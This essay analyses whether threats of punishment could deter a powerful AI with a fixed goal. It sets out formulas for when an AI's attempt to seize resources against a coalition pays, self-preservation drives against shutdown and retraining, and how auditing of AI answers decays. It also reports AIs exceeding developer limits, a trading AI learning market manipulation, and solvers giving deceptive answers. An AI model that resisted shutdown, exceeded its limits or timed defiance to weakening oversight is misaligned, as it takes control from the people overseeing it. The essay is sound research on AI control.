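# Whether coordinated punishment could deter a powerful AI agent with a fixed goal

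## Background: deterrence and an agent whose goal cannot be changed

Deterrence means discouraging someone from an action by making them expect to be worse off if they take it. States use it against invasion, and courts use it against crime. Since the 1950s, strategists have developed a large body of theory about it, mostly with nuclear weapons in mind. Whether deterrence could restrain a powerful AI system is a newer question. The hard case is a system with a goal that nobody can change and that conflicts with what nearly everyone else wants.

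The standard example of an agent with a fixed goal, made famous by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, is an AI that ranks possible futures only by how many paperclips they contain. People, firms, governments and perhaps other AI systems want steel, land and electricity for their own purposes. Suppose some of them form a coalition, which here means any group of agents, human or AI, that oppose the AI's goal and could act together against it. They threaten to wreck the wire mills the AI already runs if it seizes a certain steelworks. The question is whether this threat would deter it.

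A threat can deter an AI that cares only about paperclips without making it care about anything else. The AI can compare the paperclips it expects from seizing the steelworks, allowing for the chance that it fails and loses its mills, with the paperclips it expects from leaving the steelworks alone. If it expects fewer from the seizure, it has a reason of its own to hold off. An agent with a fixed goal can still choose its means by their expected results, and deterrence acts on that choice. How likely success must be before an attempt is worthwhile for the AI depends on what it stands to gain and lose, where an attempt is any act of defiance, by force or by deceit.

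### Deterring, compelling, disarming and reforming

In *The Art of Commitment* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling used "deter" in its dictionary sense of preventing an action through fear of its consequences. Lawrence Freedman's *Introduction* (2021) to a Dutch review of deterrence research traces the idea to criminology. Jeremy Bentham, who proposed the word "determent", assumed that criminals were rational enough to weigh likely punishment against the gains of crime. On Freedman's account, A deters B by convincing B that the harm B suffers from taking a specified step will outweigh the gains, so B's perception of the threat matters as much as A's intent. A coalition fully able to wreck the mills would not deter the AI if the AI did not believe it had that ability.

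Schelling distinguished deterrence from compellence, a threat meant to make an adversary do something. Telling the AI to keep out of the steelworks is deterrence. Telling it to give back a steelworks it already occupies is compellence, which is usually harder. A coalition can deter by preparing its threat and waiting, with no deadline, but to compel it often has to begin the punishment and continue until the AI gives way, so it needs a punishment it can bear to keep inflicting. "Go back" is also a vaguer demand than "stay out," because it doesn't specify how far. Schelling added that stopping something already under way, such as harassment or subversion, is somewhat like compellence. A coalition would face some of the same difficulties if it noticed only after a year that the AI had been quietly stockpiling steel.

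Disarming is different again, because the AI's preferences no longer matter once the coalition cuts the power to its computers. Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, another chapter of the same book, called this brute force. He pointed out that force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, whereas hurting requires a victim with something to lose. One instrument can serve both purposes. For example, holding many criminals is a sign that a prison is succeeding if its aim is to confine them, but a sign that it is failing if its aim is to frighten people out of committing crimes.

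An off-switch can likewise both stop an AI and deter it. In *Principles for new ASI Safety Paradigms*, Wittkotter and Yampolskiy (2021) proposed equipping all computing devices with the means to kill a superintelligent AI, partly so that humans could use them and partly so that the AI would behave because it knew about them. In their view, earlier game-theoretic work on shutting AI down had not fully accounted for this deterrent use.

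Reforming an agent means changing its goal, for instance by retraining it, so that it no longer wants what the coalition forbids. The paperclip example rules out reform by assumption, but it does not rule out deterrence. The American strategist Glenn Snyder wrote that deterrence works on an enemy's intentions, while defence reduces the enemy's capability (quoted in Yamashita, *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*). An intention in this sense is a plan to do some particular thing, and an agent can drop a plan without changing its goal.

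### Punishment and denial

*Deterrence and Defense* (Snyder, 1961) also draws the field's most influential distinction, between deterrence by punishment and deterrence by denial. Punishment discourages an attempt by threatening a penalty afterward, while denial discourages it by making it unlikely to succeed. The coalition relies on punishment when it threatens the wire mills, and would rely on denial if it instead put guards and good locks on the steelworks. Schaub (2009) treats both as ways to change a single comparison, in which the adversary weighs the expected value of complying against that of defying. Denial reduces what the adversary can expect to gain from defiance, and punishment increases what it can expect to lose.

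Snyder admitted that the line between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment is not perfectly sharp. Guards who shoot at intruders, for example, make a break-in both more likely to fail and more painful. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* sorts such cases by whether the threatened means are offensive and whether the deterring side would use them before or after the unwanted act. Timing is the more useful test for an AI, because a coalition that plans to punish afterwards must first find out that the act has happened.

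Most classic studies judge denial to be more reliable than punishment, according to Michael Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence*. Troops in an invader's path are hard to misread, but an aggressor can more easily persuade itself that a defender who threatens punishment will be too afraid of the consequences to carry out its threat. Yamashita, drawing on Snyder, describes a trade-off in which punishment threatens greater damage but the defender is less likely to go through with it. Punishment also requires the defender to know who is responsible, as Freedman observes, whereas a well-protected system resists whoever attacks it.

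Strategists have nonetheless given punishment most of their attention, as *Beyond deterrence* (2023) notes, and there is a particular reason to do the same with a very capable AI. For denial, the coalition has to foresee the AI's ways in and block them. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy assume an adversary that could modify any software and steal any encryption key it needed, so software locks would offer little protection against it. A threat to punish can survive the failure of the locks, but only if the coalition comes through the attempt still able to retaliate.

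### The assurance inside a threat

A threat works only if the agent believes it can escape the punishment by complying. Schelling's example in *The Art of Commitment* is the warning "One more step and I shoot", which deters only if the listener also takes it as an assurance that he won't be shot if he stops. If the AI expects the coalition to wreck its mills next year whatever it does, staying out of the steelworks won't protect them, and it may as well try to get in now. Schelling saw the same danger in discussions of surprise attack, because an enemy who believes an attack is coming anyway has more reason to strike, and to strike quickly.

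Coercion also requires some overlap of interests. Schelling argued that if each side's greatest delight were the other's pain, they would go on hurting each other. The interests of the paperclip AI and its opponents do overlap somewhat. The coalition doesn't object to paperclips as such, and the AI opposes people only because they use steel and get in its way. Both would lose from a fight that destroyed the mills and the steelworks.

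Even so, the coalition would find it hard to make this promise sincerely. Members who worry about what the AI could do in ten years have a standing reason to disarm it while they can, and the AI can work that out. The promise becomes a little more credible with time because, as Schelling noted, events confirm the assurance for as long as the deterred side holds back and the other side does not attack.

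### Four properties that are easy to confuse

People who doubt that anyone could deter such an AI may call it fanatical or say that nobody can reason with it. These descriptions conflate four properties that an agent may have separately.

A goal is *fixed* if the agent will not revise it, whatever anyone offers or threatens. The paperclip AI has a fixed goal, but it can pursue that goal in different ways, such as manufacturing, trading, stealing or waiting.

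A goal is *non-negotiable* if the agent will not trade any of it away or settle for achieving only part of it. This is a stronger condition than having a fixed goal, and the paperclip AI as described does not meet it. If the coalition guaranteed it a supply of wire every year in return for leaving the steelworks alone, the AI would compare how many paperclips it could make with and without the deal, and might well accept.

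A goal is *all-or-nothing* if partial success is worth no more to the agent than failure. For example, an AI would have such a goal if it wanted all the iron on Earth made into paperclips and saw no value in converting only ninety-nine per cent of it. This differs from non-negotiability, which concerns what an agent will agree to rather than how it values outcomes.

In human conflicts the last two often occur together. In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) cite Hassner's argument that disputes over sacred places admit no compromise because each side will accept only complete victory, and Blattman's argument that pride or ideology can have the same effect. Baliga and Sjöström accept that when no compromise is possible, no peaceful settlement could have left both sides better off than fighting, and they leave such cases out of their survey. But an indivisible prize does not always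 rule out a deal. Two sides could in theory toss a coin for it, although Powell has pointed out that they may be unable to commit to respecting the result. They could also add other issues to the bargain, as Fearon suggested.

An AI that refuses every compromise and values only complete success can still be deterred. It would have reason to wait if it saw that an attempt this year would probably fail and ruin its chance of a better one later. But threatening punishment won't deter it if it sees no later chance, because complying is then worth no more to it than being defeated.

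*Indifference to consequences* is another matter. An agent is indifferent in this sense if it does not choose its acts by what it expects to follow from them: it takes steel wherever it finds steel, as water runs downhill. Deterrence operates by changing expected consequences, so by definition it cannot reach this agent. Schelling remarked in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that a driver who threatens a collision will get nowhere with an unmanned vehicle. Walls and off-switches would still work. The paperclip AI lies at the opposite extreme, since it does nothing except for the sake of consequences. (An AI might also train itself to ignore threats so that others would stop making them, but that would be a strategy, and a calculating one.)

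### Why almost any goal gives an agent something to lose

Unlike the unmanned vehicle, an AI may have something at stake even if it doesn't feel pain or fear death. The usual argument for this goes back to *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), which argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will show certain tendencies unless someone explicitly counteracts them, including drives to protect themselves from harm, to acquire resources and to use them efficiently.

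The paperclip AI predicts how many paperclips the world will contain if it keeps running, and how many if someone destroys it. As long as it expects to do more for paperclips than whatever would replace it, it predicts more of them if it survives, so it has a reason to survive even if it has no instinct to do so. By the same reasoning, it has a reason to acquire more steel and computers, and to protect its goal, because a version of the AI that wanted something else would make fewer paperclips.

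The same argument applies to an agent whose goal is to produce postage stamps or mathematical proofs instead of paperclips. Bostrom later defended the general claim as the instrumental convergence thesis, which LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* summarises as the view that a few goals are useful for reaching almost any final goal. EA Forum's *Instrumental convergence thesis* gives the usual list of these goals as self-preservation, goal preservation and resource acquisition.

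AI researcher Yann LeCun has objected that AI systems have not been through natural selection and so need not want to survive or dominate. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy, who report the objection, answer that an AI could pick up a need for survival from humans, and that safety planning should assume it will resist shutdown because nobody can get reliable evidence in advance. LeCun's objection is a good argument against an inborn urge to live, but it is weaker against Omohundro's argument, which requires only an agent that plans ahead for its goal.

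The argument has limits. An AI that could finish its task within the hour, or that expected an equally able successor, would have little reason to preserve itself. Omohundro himself discusses exceptional systems that would want to change their utility functions, the numerical scales they use to rank outcomes.

The AI wants resources, which gives it a motive to defy the coalition, because the steelworks would help it make more paperclips. It also gives the coalition something to threaten, since the AI already has mills, computers and running time that it could lose. An agent with no use for any of these would be less dangerous but also harder to threaten. Wittkotter and Yampolskiy want future systems to be designed to be mortal and vulnerable so that humans can deter them.

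Current AI systems only partly resemble the paperclip AI. They pursue assigned tasks persistently, and in several incidents in 2026 they kept going past limits their developers had set. But nobody has shown that any of them has a stable long-term goal across different tasks, let alone one that would survive retraining.

### The order of events

If the AI does try to take the steelworks, the coalition can carry out its threat only under several conditions. First, it has to detect the attempt and trace it to this AI while it can still respond. Its members then have to decide to punish, although they will now lose something by punishing and may not recover the steelworks. Finally, the punishment has to work, which means reaching the mills or whatever else the AI values before the AI can move or replace it.

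The AI considers this whole sequence before it acts, and it discounts the threat at every stage where it expects the coalition to fail. According to Freedman, a defender that detects a move too late has to recover a position it has already lost, and the other side may now be deterring the defender to protect the new status quo.

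## The agent's calculation: when an attempt pays

Before it tries to seize the steelworks, the paperclip AI has three outcomes to compare. Let W be the number of paperclips it expects if the seizure succeeds, C the number if it complies, and L the number if the attempt fails and the coalition punishes it. Let s be the AI's own estimate of its chance of success. An attempt is then worth sW + (1 − s)L paperclips on average, and the AI will make one when

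sW + (1 − s)L > C.

Collecting the terms in s gives L + s(W − L) > C. Subtracting L from both sides and dividing by W − L gives the break-even chance, s*, above which an attempt pays:

s* = (C − L) / (W − L).

The numerator is what the AI puts at risk by defying the coalition, and the denominator is the difference in value between winning and losing. The formula assumes that W > C > L. If complying were worth more than winning, the AI would have no reason to make an attempt.

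Suppose the AI expects 100 million paperclips if it complies, 500 million if it takes the steelworks, and none if it fails and the coalition wrecks its mills. Then s*, the break-even chance of success, is 100/500, or 0.2, and the AI should attempt the seizure if it thinks its chance is higher than that.

### What moves the threshold

A milder punishment lowers the threshold. If the coalition wrecked only half the mills and left the AI with 50 million paperclips, s* would fall to 50/450, or about 0.11. A bigger prize also lowers it. If the steelworks were worth a billion paperclips, s* would be 0.1. Making compliance more rewarding raises the threshold. If the coalition sold the AI enough wire to raise C to 150 million, s* would be 0.3.

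Raising C increases the threshold by more than lowering L by the same amount. The AI gets C for certain if it complies, but it gets L only if its attempt fails, which has a probability of 1 − s* at the break-even point. In the example, a million paperclips of extra punishment deters about as well as 0.8 million of extra reward. The two effects are nearly equal when s* is very small.

Without assurance, the AI expects to lose its mills even if it complies, so C falls towards L and the threshold falls towards zero. Mistaken punishment also lowers the threshold, but by less. If a compliant AI has a one-in-ten chance of losing its mills for something it did not do, s* falls by a tenth, from 0.2 to 0.18.

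All of these numbers are the AI's own estimates, so an AI that put its chance of success at 0.3 would still try even if the coalition could actually stop nine attempts out of ten. Likewise, a weak coalition could deter an AI that overestimated the coalition's strength.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes the same comparison in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, which asks when an AI would rationally try to take over the world. In a later essay, he illustrates it with an employee who could hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with $10 million, but she would then have to live on the run under another name. Under the formula, she would steal only if success would improve her life by more than failure would worsen it.

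Carlsmith adds that the employee may dislike lying and stealing, which makes even a successful theft worth less to her. The paperclip AI has no such scruples, but an AI with more varied motives might. Carlsmith also points out that some failures are worse for her than others. She might try to break into the system and fail, with nobody noticing, which would leave her little worse off.

One commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* guessed that an AI with alien values would value its best peaceful option at very close to zero. If that is right, C is barely above L for such an AI, and even a slim chance of success would justify an attempt. Deterrence therefore depends as much on how much the AI could get by complying as on how badly the coalition could hurt it.

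### Ten AIs and a posse

In *Defect or Cooperate*, Reay (2018) works through a case where the coalition is made up of other AIs. Ten AIs of roughly equal power are loose on the internet, each with a tenth of the available computers. One, Clippy, wants paperclips, and another wants toothbrushes. Reay assumes that all ten AIs' goals conflict completely, so matter used for one AI's goal is worth nothing to the other nine.

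If Clippy tries to grab everything and succeeds, it gets the whole pool. If it fails, the others, whom Reay calls a posse, destroy it and it gets nothing. If it cooperates, it ends up with a tenth, provided that none of the other AIs makes a successful grab. Reay writes F for the chance that Clippy's grab succeeds and G for the chance that cooperation holds. Clippy's expected share of the total is 0.1 × G if it cooperates and F if it attempts a grab, so it cooperates if G is more than ten times F. Reay puts the total at about 10<sup>30</sup> paperclip-years for the solar system, but this number doesn't affect the choice because it multiplies both sides.

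He then tries three levels of "posse efficiency", the chance that the others detect and destroy a defector in time, and assumes G is about 1 − F.

| Posse efficiency | Expected share from cooperating | Expected share from a grab | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.099 | 0.01 | Cooperate |
| 90% | 0.09 | 0.10 | Grab, narrowly |
| 50% | 0.05 | 0.50 | Grab |

Reay says that if the posse stops 90% of grabs, it might be worth Clippy "having a go", and that at 50% every AI whose values allowed it would defect immediately. Clippy breaks even when 0.1 × (1 − F) = F, which gives F = 1/11, so the posse has to stop about 91% of grabs to deter it. If Clippy is sure that no rival will defect, G is 1 and the break-even point is F = 1/10. The general formula gives the same result when W = 1, C = 0.1 and L = 0.

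The small difference between 1/11 and 1/10 shows that each AI's choice depends on what it expects the others to do. Suppose a grab has a 9.5% chance of success. Clippy should hold back if it expects all the others to hold back, but should attempt a grab if it expects one of them to try. The effect grows with the number of likely defectors. If Clippy expected each of its nine rivals to make one attempt, and the posse had a 90% chance of stopping each attempt, cooperation would have only about a 39% chance of surviving. Clippy's break-even chance of success would then fall to about 4%.

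Reay calls his assumption of total conflict pessimistic, since many goals leave room for shared projects. If cooperation were worth 30% as much to Clippy as a successful grab, instead of 10%, the posse would need to stop only 70% of grabs. He also considers a less favourable case, in which the other AIs are all friendly to humans and Clippy expects them to demand its source code sooner or later, discover its real goal and destroy it. In that case, Clippy would expect cooperation only to delay its destruction.

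### Three things the coalition has to get right

A reader of Reay's post objected that the argument depends on how anyone would actually kill an AI, which the post leaves open. A figure such as 90% combines the chances of detection, response and effective punishment. Let d be the chance that the coalition detects the attempt and attributes it to the right agent in time, r the chance that it then acts, and v the chance that its action works, which here means that it both defeats the attempt and inflicts the punishment. If every attempt that the coalition does not stop succeeds, then

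s = 1 − d·r·v.

Because each chance already assumes that the previous step has gone well, multiplying them does not require the steps to be independent.

With Reay's stakes and no other defectors, the coalition has to keep s below 0.1, so the product of d, r and v must exceed 0.9. If the three are equal, each must be about 0.97. If each is 0.9, the product is only 0.73 and the AI has a 27% chance of success. The product can't be larger than its smallest factor, so a coalition that detects only 85% of attempts in time cannot reach 0.9, however determined and well armed it is.

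Assuming that an unstopped attempt always succeeds may somewhat overstate the difficulty of the coalition's task. Suppose good locks would defeat half of the attempts that go unpunished, and that an AI they defeat is no worse off than if it had complied. With the same stakes, the product then has to exceed about 0.82, and each of three equal factors about 0.94. Denial can thus make up for some weakness in punishment, although an AI that has lost nothing by failing can try again.

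### Becker's criminals

The economist Gary Becker applied this kind of calculation to human offenders. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence if the utility he expects from it exceeds what he could get by spending his time and resources in other ways. On this view criminals need not have different basic motives from other people, only different costs and benefits. Becker wrote the expected utility of an offence as

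pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y),

where p is the chance of conviction, Y the income from the offence, f the money equivalent of the punishment, and U the offender's utility. U(Y) corresponds to W and U(Y − f) to L, while p does the work of d·r·v.

Raising either p or f makes crime less attractive, so certainty and severity can substitute for each other. How well they substitute depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A risk-neutral offender cares only about the average result, so a 50% chance of a $1,000 fine deters them as much as a 10% chance of a $5,000 fine, because both cost $500 on average. Becker showed that a given percentage increase in p deters more than the same increase in f if offenders like risk, and less if they dislike it.

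Police and courts are expensive, whereas a large fine may cost little more to collect than a small one. If offenders are risk-neutral, society can therefore save money by catching very few and punishing them very severely. Dhami and al-Nowaihi (2011), in *An extension of the Becker proposition to non-expected utility theory*, call this the Becker proposition and quote the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm's summary of it: "hang offenders with probability zero."

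An AI that ranks its options by the expected number of paperclips is risk-neutral about paperclips, so the proposition might seem to suit it perfectly. A coalition with poor detection would simply make its threats more terrible. The condition for deterring an attempt can be rearranged to show when this works:

d·r·v × (W − L) ≥ W − C.

If the chance of punishment halves, the gap between winning and losing has to double to deter the AI. In the steelworks example, W − C is 400 million paperclips and W − L is 500 million, so the coalition needs a product of at least 0.8. To deter the AI with a product of 0.4, it would have to widen the gap to a billion by leaving the AI with minus 500 million paperclips, which no punishment can do. Once the AI stands to lose everything, the coalition needs a product of at least 1 − C/W, and a more severe punishment can't lower that minimum.

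Human courts face a similar limit, because an offender can't pay a fine larger than his wealth. Dhami and al-Nowaihi list bankruptcy among several reasons why Becker's proposition may fail. They also note that very large penalties do great harm when courts convict an innocent person, that the public may refuse to accept such penalties as fair, and that they give offenders more reason to bribe the people enforcing the law. A coalition could face each of these problems. If members think a punishment is excessive, they may be reluctant to carry it out, and raising the severity would then lower r.

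Becker was also asking a different question from the coalition's. He wanted to know how many offences a society should tolerate, given what it costs to prevent them. A society can survive a good deal of unpunished theft, but the coalition might not recover from a seizure of power. If it relied on a one-in-ten chance of a dreadful punishment, and the AI misjudged the danger or did not believe in it, the AI's attempt would succeed nine times out of ten.

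### Enforcers with incentives of their own

The calculation so far treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but it depends on people or machines with their own incentives to be vigilant or lazy. Becker and George Stigler made this point about police and other enforcers in a 1974 paper. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to the training of language models.

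The basic model has two players. A solver produces answers and gets an extra benefit from giving a persuasive but wrong one. An auditor decides whether to have the answer checked. If a check exposes a wrong answer, the solver's reward is reduced. The solver does better by answering honestly when the chance of an audit, multiplied by this penalty, exceeds the benefit of cheating, which is Becker's condition again. The auditor earns a reward for each wrong answer it catches, but it loses some reward for every audit and more for a false alarm.

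If the solver is always honest, auditing is a waste of effort and the auditor does better to stop. Once it stops, cheating pays, and once the solver cheats, auditing becomes worthwhile again. Under the ordinary assumptions of the model, the only equilibrium is one in which both players randomise:

- chance of an audit = benefit of cheating / penalty;
- chance of an honest answer = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

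In equilibrium, a harsher penalty leads to less checking and the same amount of cheating. If the benefit of cheating is 1 and the penalty is 2, the auditor checks half the answers. If the penalty rises to 10, it checks a tenth of them. The solver's honesty doesn't change, because the penalty does not appear in the second expression.

This matters for a coalition because successful deterrence may lower d. If the paperclip AI behaves well for years, the members paying to watch it will wonder whether they still need to, and the AI can anticipate this. One remedy is to ensure that some checking happens whether or not the auditor wants it. Agarwal and colleagues propose sending a separate judge a random share of the answers the auditor has approved, and penalising the auditor for errors the judge finds.

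Agarwal and colleagues also tested a version of the game on programming problems, using two copies of a small language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The solver wrote code or declined to answer, and the auditor could write a test to expose a bug. Because no fixed set of rewards gave a stable and desirable result in theory, they used a controller that tried eight reward schemes during training and favoured those that were working best. The share of problems the solver answered wrongly fell from 62% to 29%, while it stayed at about 60% under the best alternative. They report this as a 52% reduction. On a separate set of 400 problems, the rate of wrong answers was 32% lower than under a simple fixed reward.

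The result most relevant to deterrence came from one of the fixed schemes. As the solver improved, the auditor almost stopped checking. Partway through training, it was flagging nothing 99.7% of the time, and errors went unnoticed. The model predicts this decline in checking.

The evidence is still thin. Each method was trained only once, on tasks where running the code shows fairly clearly whether an answer is right. Part of the improvement came from the solver declining to answer more often, and it solved fewer of the separate problems than the model trained with the simple fixed reward. It mostly declined problems it would have got wrong, though. When the experimenters forced it to attempt the validation problems it had skipped, 86% of its answers were wrong, compared with 58% across all the validation problems.

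This kind of penalty also differs from a threat. Training penalises a model by adjusting it to make it less likely to repeat the behaviour, which is closer to reforming an agent than to deterring one. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't assume the model reasons about rewards. To be deterred, an AI with a fixed goal would have to foresee the penalty and choose to avoid it. The finding about the auditor applies more easily to deterrence, since it concerns the side doing the punishing.

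### Whether real agents calculate this way

Many people would object that nobody decides like this. Dhami and al-Nowaihi review decades of experiments in which people depart from expected utility theory. People judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, feel losses more keenly than equal gains, and do not weigh probabilities in proportion to their size. For tax evasion, they report that the theory's predictions can be wrong by a factor of up to a hundred. The predictions can also go in the wrong direction, since under plausible assumptions the theory predicts that people evade less when tax rates rise.

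Becker argued that his approach requires only that people respond to incentives in roughly the right direction, not that they have perfect knowledge or perform "lightning-fast calculation". Dhami and al-Nowaihi give this some support by showing that the Becker proposition still holds under two leading alternatives to expected utility, including cumulative prospect theory, which incorporates the habits just described. But a coalition relying on the break-even formula needs the agent to respond more precisely than that. If an agent treated a 10% chance of success as though it were 25%, it would attempt the steelworks in a case where the formula predicts compliance.

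A capable AI pursuing a single goal should follow the formula more closely than people do. Every departure leaves it with fewer paperclips on average, by its own estimate, so it has a reason to find and correct such errors. Developers are also pushing in this direction for commercial reasons. Carlsmith argues that companies want systems that can search through possible plans, compare them against some criterion and carry out the best one, because running a business or a long research project requires this.

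This argument is about where AI systems are heading, and Carlsmith says it is "very far from obvious" that they will reason using anything like expected value. He also points out that a language model may be able to plan without using that ability to decide what it does, and that an AI might never consider a rogue plan that would have served it well.

Accurate estimates of s, the AI's chance of success, do not always help the coalition either. An AI that holds back when the coalition is strong will also notice when the coalition has become weak. Carlsmith observes that the classic arguments for AI takeover assume a system so powerful that it would almost certainly succeed. For such an AI, s is close to 1, so the penalty for failure hardly affects its decision, and it will make the attempt if it values winning even slightly more than complying.

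## What punishment can take from an agent with a fixed goal

When an AI runs a real risk of failing, the coalition's threat works by endangering something the AI values. How much a punishment takes from the AI depends on the AI's goal. Suppose an AI gets a tenth of the world's resources if it complies, all of them if it tries to seize them all and succeeds, and none if it tries and fails. One AI might try however small its chance of success, while another would refuse even a small risk of failure.

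If having everything is worth 1 to the AI and having nothing is worth 0, the break-even chance s* equals the value it places on having a tenth of everything.

### The shape of the goal

An AI with a linear goal values ten times the resources ten times as much, so its break-even chance is 10%, as for Clippy in Reay's example. Another AI might value resources by their square root, so that each further share adds less than the one before. A tenth of the resources is then worth about 32% as much to it as all of them, so its break-even chance is about 32%.

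For some goals, the break-even chance of success is 1 or 0. An AI that wants a set number of paperclips, and can make them all with a tenth of the resources, gains nothing by taking the rest. Its break-even chance is 1, so no risk is worth taking. Another AI might want to build a single machine that needs more than half of all resources and is useless until complete. A tenth of the resources is worth nothing to this AI, so its break-even chance is 0 and it should take any chance of success.

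| Goal | Value of a tenth | Break-even chance s* | Share of attempts the coalition must stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear in resources | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90% |
| Square root of resources | 0.32 | 0.32 | 68% |
| Fully met by a tenth | 1 | 1 | 0% |
| Needs more than half | 0 | 0 | 100% |

The final column assumes, as before, that every attempt the coalition fails to stop succeeds. A coalition that could stop 80% of attempts would deter the AI with the square-root goal but not the one with the linear goal. If d, r and v were all equal, each would have to be about 0.88 to deter the AI with the square-root goal and about 0.97 to deter the one with the linear goal.

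Knowing what an AI wants isn't enough to tell how much of its goal it could achieve with a given share of resources. The paperclip AI values every paperclip equally, but if some ore is easy to reach and the rest lies deep underground, the first tenth of the resources may yield far more than a tenth of the paperclips. If only gigantic factories are efficient, that tenth may yield far less. Asking the AI wouldn't help much, because any AI that wanted the coalition's trust would have a reason to describe its goal as modest.

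Even an AI with a modest goal may not be deterred unless it is confident that it will keep its share if it complies. Suppose the AI that needs only a tenth sees a 5% chance that the coalition will take that tenth away even if the AI complies. C then falls to 0.95, and an attempt becomes worthwhile if its chance of success is above 95%. Few attempts are that likely to succeed, but a very powerful AI might think that its own is.

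### An agent with nothing to lose

If the coalition intends to delete the AI whatever it does, C equals L and the threat cannot deter it. Retraining has much the same effect, since a retrained AI would no longer pursue the old goal. An AI with a linear goal that expects to be deleted or retrained whatever it does has a break-even chance of 0, as does the AI that needs more than half of everything.

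The gap between C and L can also shrink without closing. Suppose an AI values resources in proportion to how long it can use them, and winning would give it all of them for ten years. If it complies, it expects to keep its tenth for one year before its developer replaces it. Complying is then worth a hundredth of winning, and the coalition would have to stop 99% of attempts to deter it. Developers often replace their models. An AI that expected this, and had a lasting goal its successor would not share, would have very little to lose by not complying.

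### Making failure worse than nothing

A severe enough punishment could in theory make L negative. If failure were as bad for the AI as winning everything would be good, L would be −1, and the break-even chance for the linear goal would rise from 0.1 to 1.1/2, or 0.55. The coalition would then need to stop only 45% of attempts.

To do this, the coalition needs access to something the AI already values. For example, the paperclip AI might have a warehouse holding as many paperclips as it could make by winning. The coalition could let it keep them if it complied and threaten to melt them if it tried to win and failed. Failure would then mean losing the stock as well as future production, which L = −1 represents. If the stock were a tenth as large, L would be −0.1 and the break-even chance about 0.18. The threat would not work on an AI that had just started work and had no stock, or on one that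 cared only about paperclips it had yet to make.

This kind of threat could deter even an AI that the coalition planned to delete. If the coalition promised to spare the warehouse as long as the AI complied, C would be 0 and L would be −1, and the AI would need a better than even chance of success for an attempt to be worthwhile. But the AI would have to believe the promise, and the coalition would have to be able to reach the warehouse after a failed attempt.

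### Can a fine deter a machine?

The legal scholars Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) examine a practical version of this problem in *‘Hard AI Crime’*. They consider cases in which an AI intentionally does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no human behind the AI intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it. Their example is a trading program told to maximise profit. It learns on its own that it can make more money by "spoofing", placing large orders that it plans to cancel in order to mislead other traders. No human is culpable, and the program lacks the moral capacities that criminal law requires for blame.

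Nerantzi and Sartor argue that the law could still deter the program, because the program would treat a sanction as a loss. In their example, manipulation earns 10 units if undetected and 8 if detected, because detection damages the trader's reputation. The chance of detection is 20%, so manipulation is worth 9.6 on average, while honest trading is worth 2. A sanction of 100 for detected manipulation reduces its average value to −10.4, so the program trades honestly.

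A fine that only cancelled the gain would not have been enough. With a fine of 10, manipulation would still be worth 7.6, and the fine has to exceed 38 before honesty pays better. At the proposed level of 100, the authorities need to detect only about 8% of cases. This is Becker's point that a more severe punishment can make up for a less certain one. It works so well here because the fine can leave the trader far worse off than if it had earned nothing.

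Nerantzi and Sartor think the economic theory of crime suits machines built to maximise a numerical measure of success better than it suits people. They accept that human offenders often don't weigh the gains from a crime against the penalty, and that punishing people purely to deter others would violate their moral rights. They think neither objection applies to these machines. They also oppose unlimited fines, partly because breaking the law is sometimes justified, as in an emergency.

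Their argument assumes that the machine's goals include making money and avoiding financial losses. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that lawyers can count on this. He quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who write that robots "don't necessarily care about money" and will maximise whatever their programmers told them to. Bonuses and penalties work on human employees because they are self-interested, which Kolt thinks AI agents arguably are not.

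Developers might be able to give an AI agent a self-interest that punishment could threaten, but Kolt warns that doing so could make matters worse. An AI assistant that cared about its own bank balance would have a conflict of interest with the person it serves. He adds that AI agents often do harm through incompetence. A customer service agent that misstates a company's policy in an unfamiliar case isn't failing for lack of motive. This point matters less for a highly capable AI that defies the coalition on purpose.

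The two positions are closer than they seem, because Nerantzi and Sartor explicitly assume what Kolt says one cannot take for granted. Both leave out the reason an AI with a long-term goal would have a use for money, whatever its designers intended. By Omohundro's argument, the paperclip AI could use money to buy wire, so a fine would hurt it. But the fine would hurt it only by reducing the number of paperclips it could make, so a fine that took everything would bring L to zero but not below.

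A fine could push L lower only if the designers made the AI value money for its own sake. That would also give it a new reason to rob the coalition, so W would rise as L fell. The designers would have to do this before the AI's goal became fixed. The same is true of an alternative that Nerantzi and Sartor discuss, a machine that treats legal rules as constraints it may not break, whatever it would gain by breaking them. Either design might help developers avoid creating an AI that nobody can deter, but it would not help a coalition already facing one.

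### Punishing the people behind the machine

Several legal scholars would rather direct the threat of punishment at people. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2024) finds a coherent case for punishing AI directly and says that doing so might deter, but rejects the idea because of its drawbacks and the radical legal changes it would require. It favours modest changes to criminal laws that target persons, perhaps with wider civil liability. Nerantzi and Sartor would require anyone deploying such an agent to give it a working compliance mechanism, where suitable technology exists. The Max Planck Institute's *AI Crime* project likewise suggests punishing only humans, namely those who fail to build in such a mechanism or who delegate carelessly to their agents.

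Threats to punish an AI's makers can work whatever the AI's goal is, because people have money, careers and liberty to lose. The prospect of prison might stop a company from releasing an AI built to make paperclips. Once that AI is running on its own, however, imprisoning its makers does not hinder it unless it still needs their help.

*Agreement not to defect (alone) can mitigate loss of control risks* (Manheim, October 2026) proposes threatening developers with punishment by the AI itself. A company or country that secretly broke an agreement limiting the development of superintelligence and built a friendly one might gain an enormous advantage. Manheim wants a broad public statement, made in advance, that any future superintelligence should refuse to reward such a developer, or should punish it by more than it gained.

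The statement would need no new enforcement body. If it became widely known, it would probably enter the AI's training data, and developers would find it hard to hide. A developer thinking of cheating would then have to worry that its own AI would side with the people it had cheated. The proposal lowers W in the break-even formula for the developer, because even a successful violation might bring it little.

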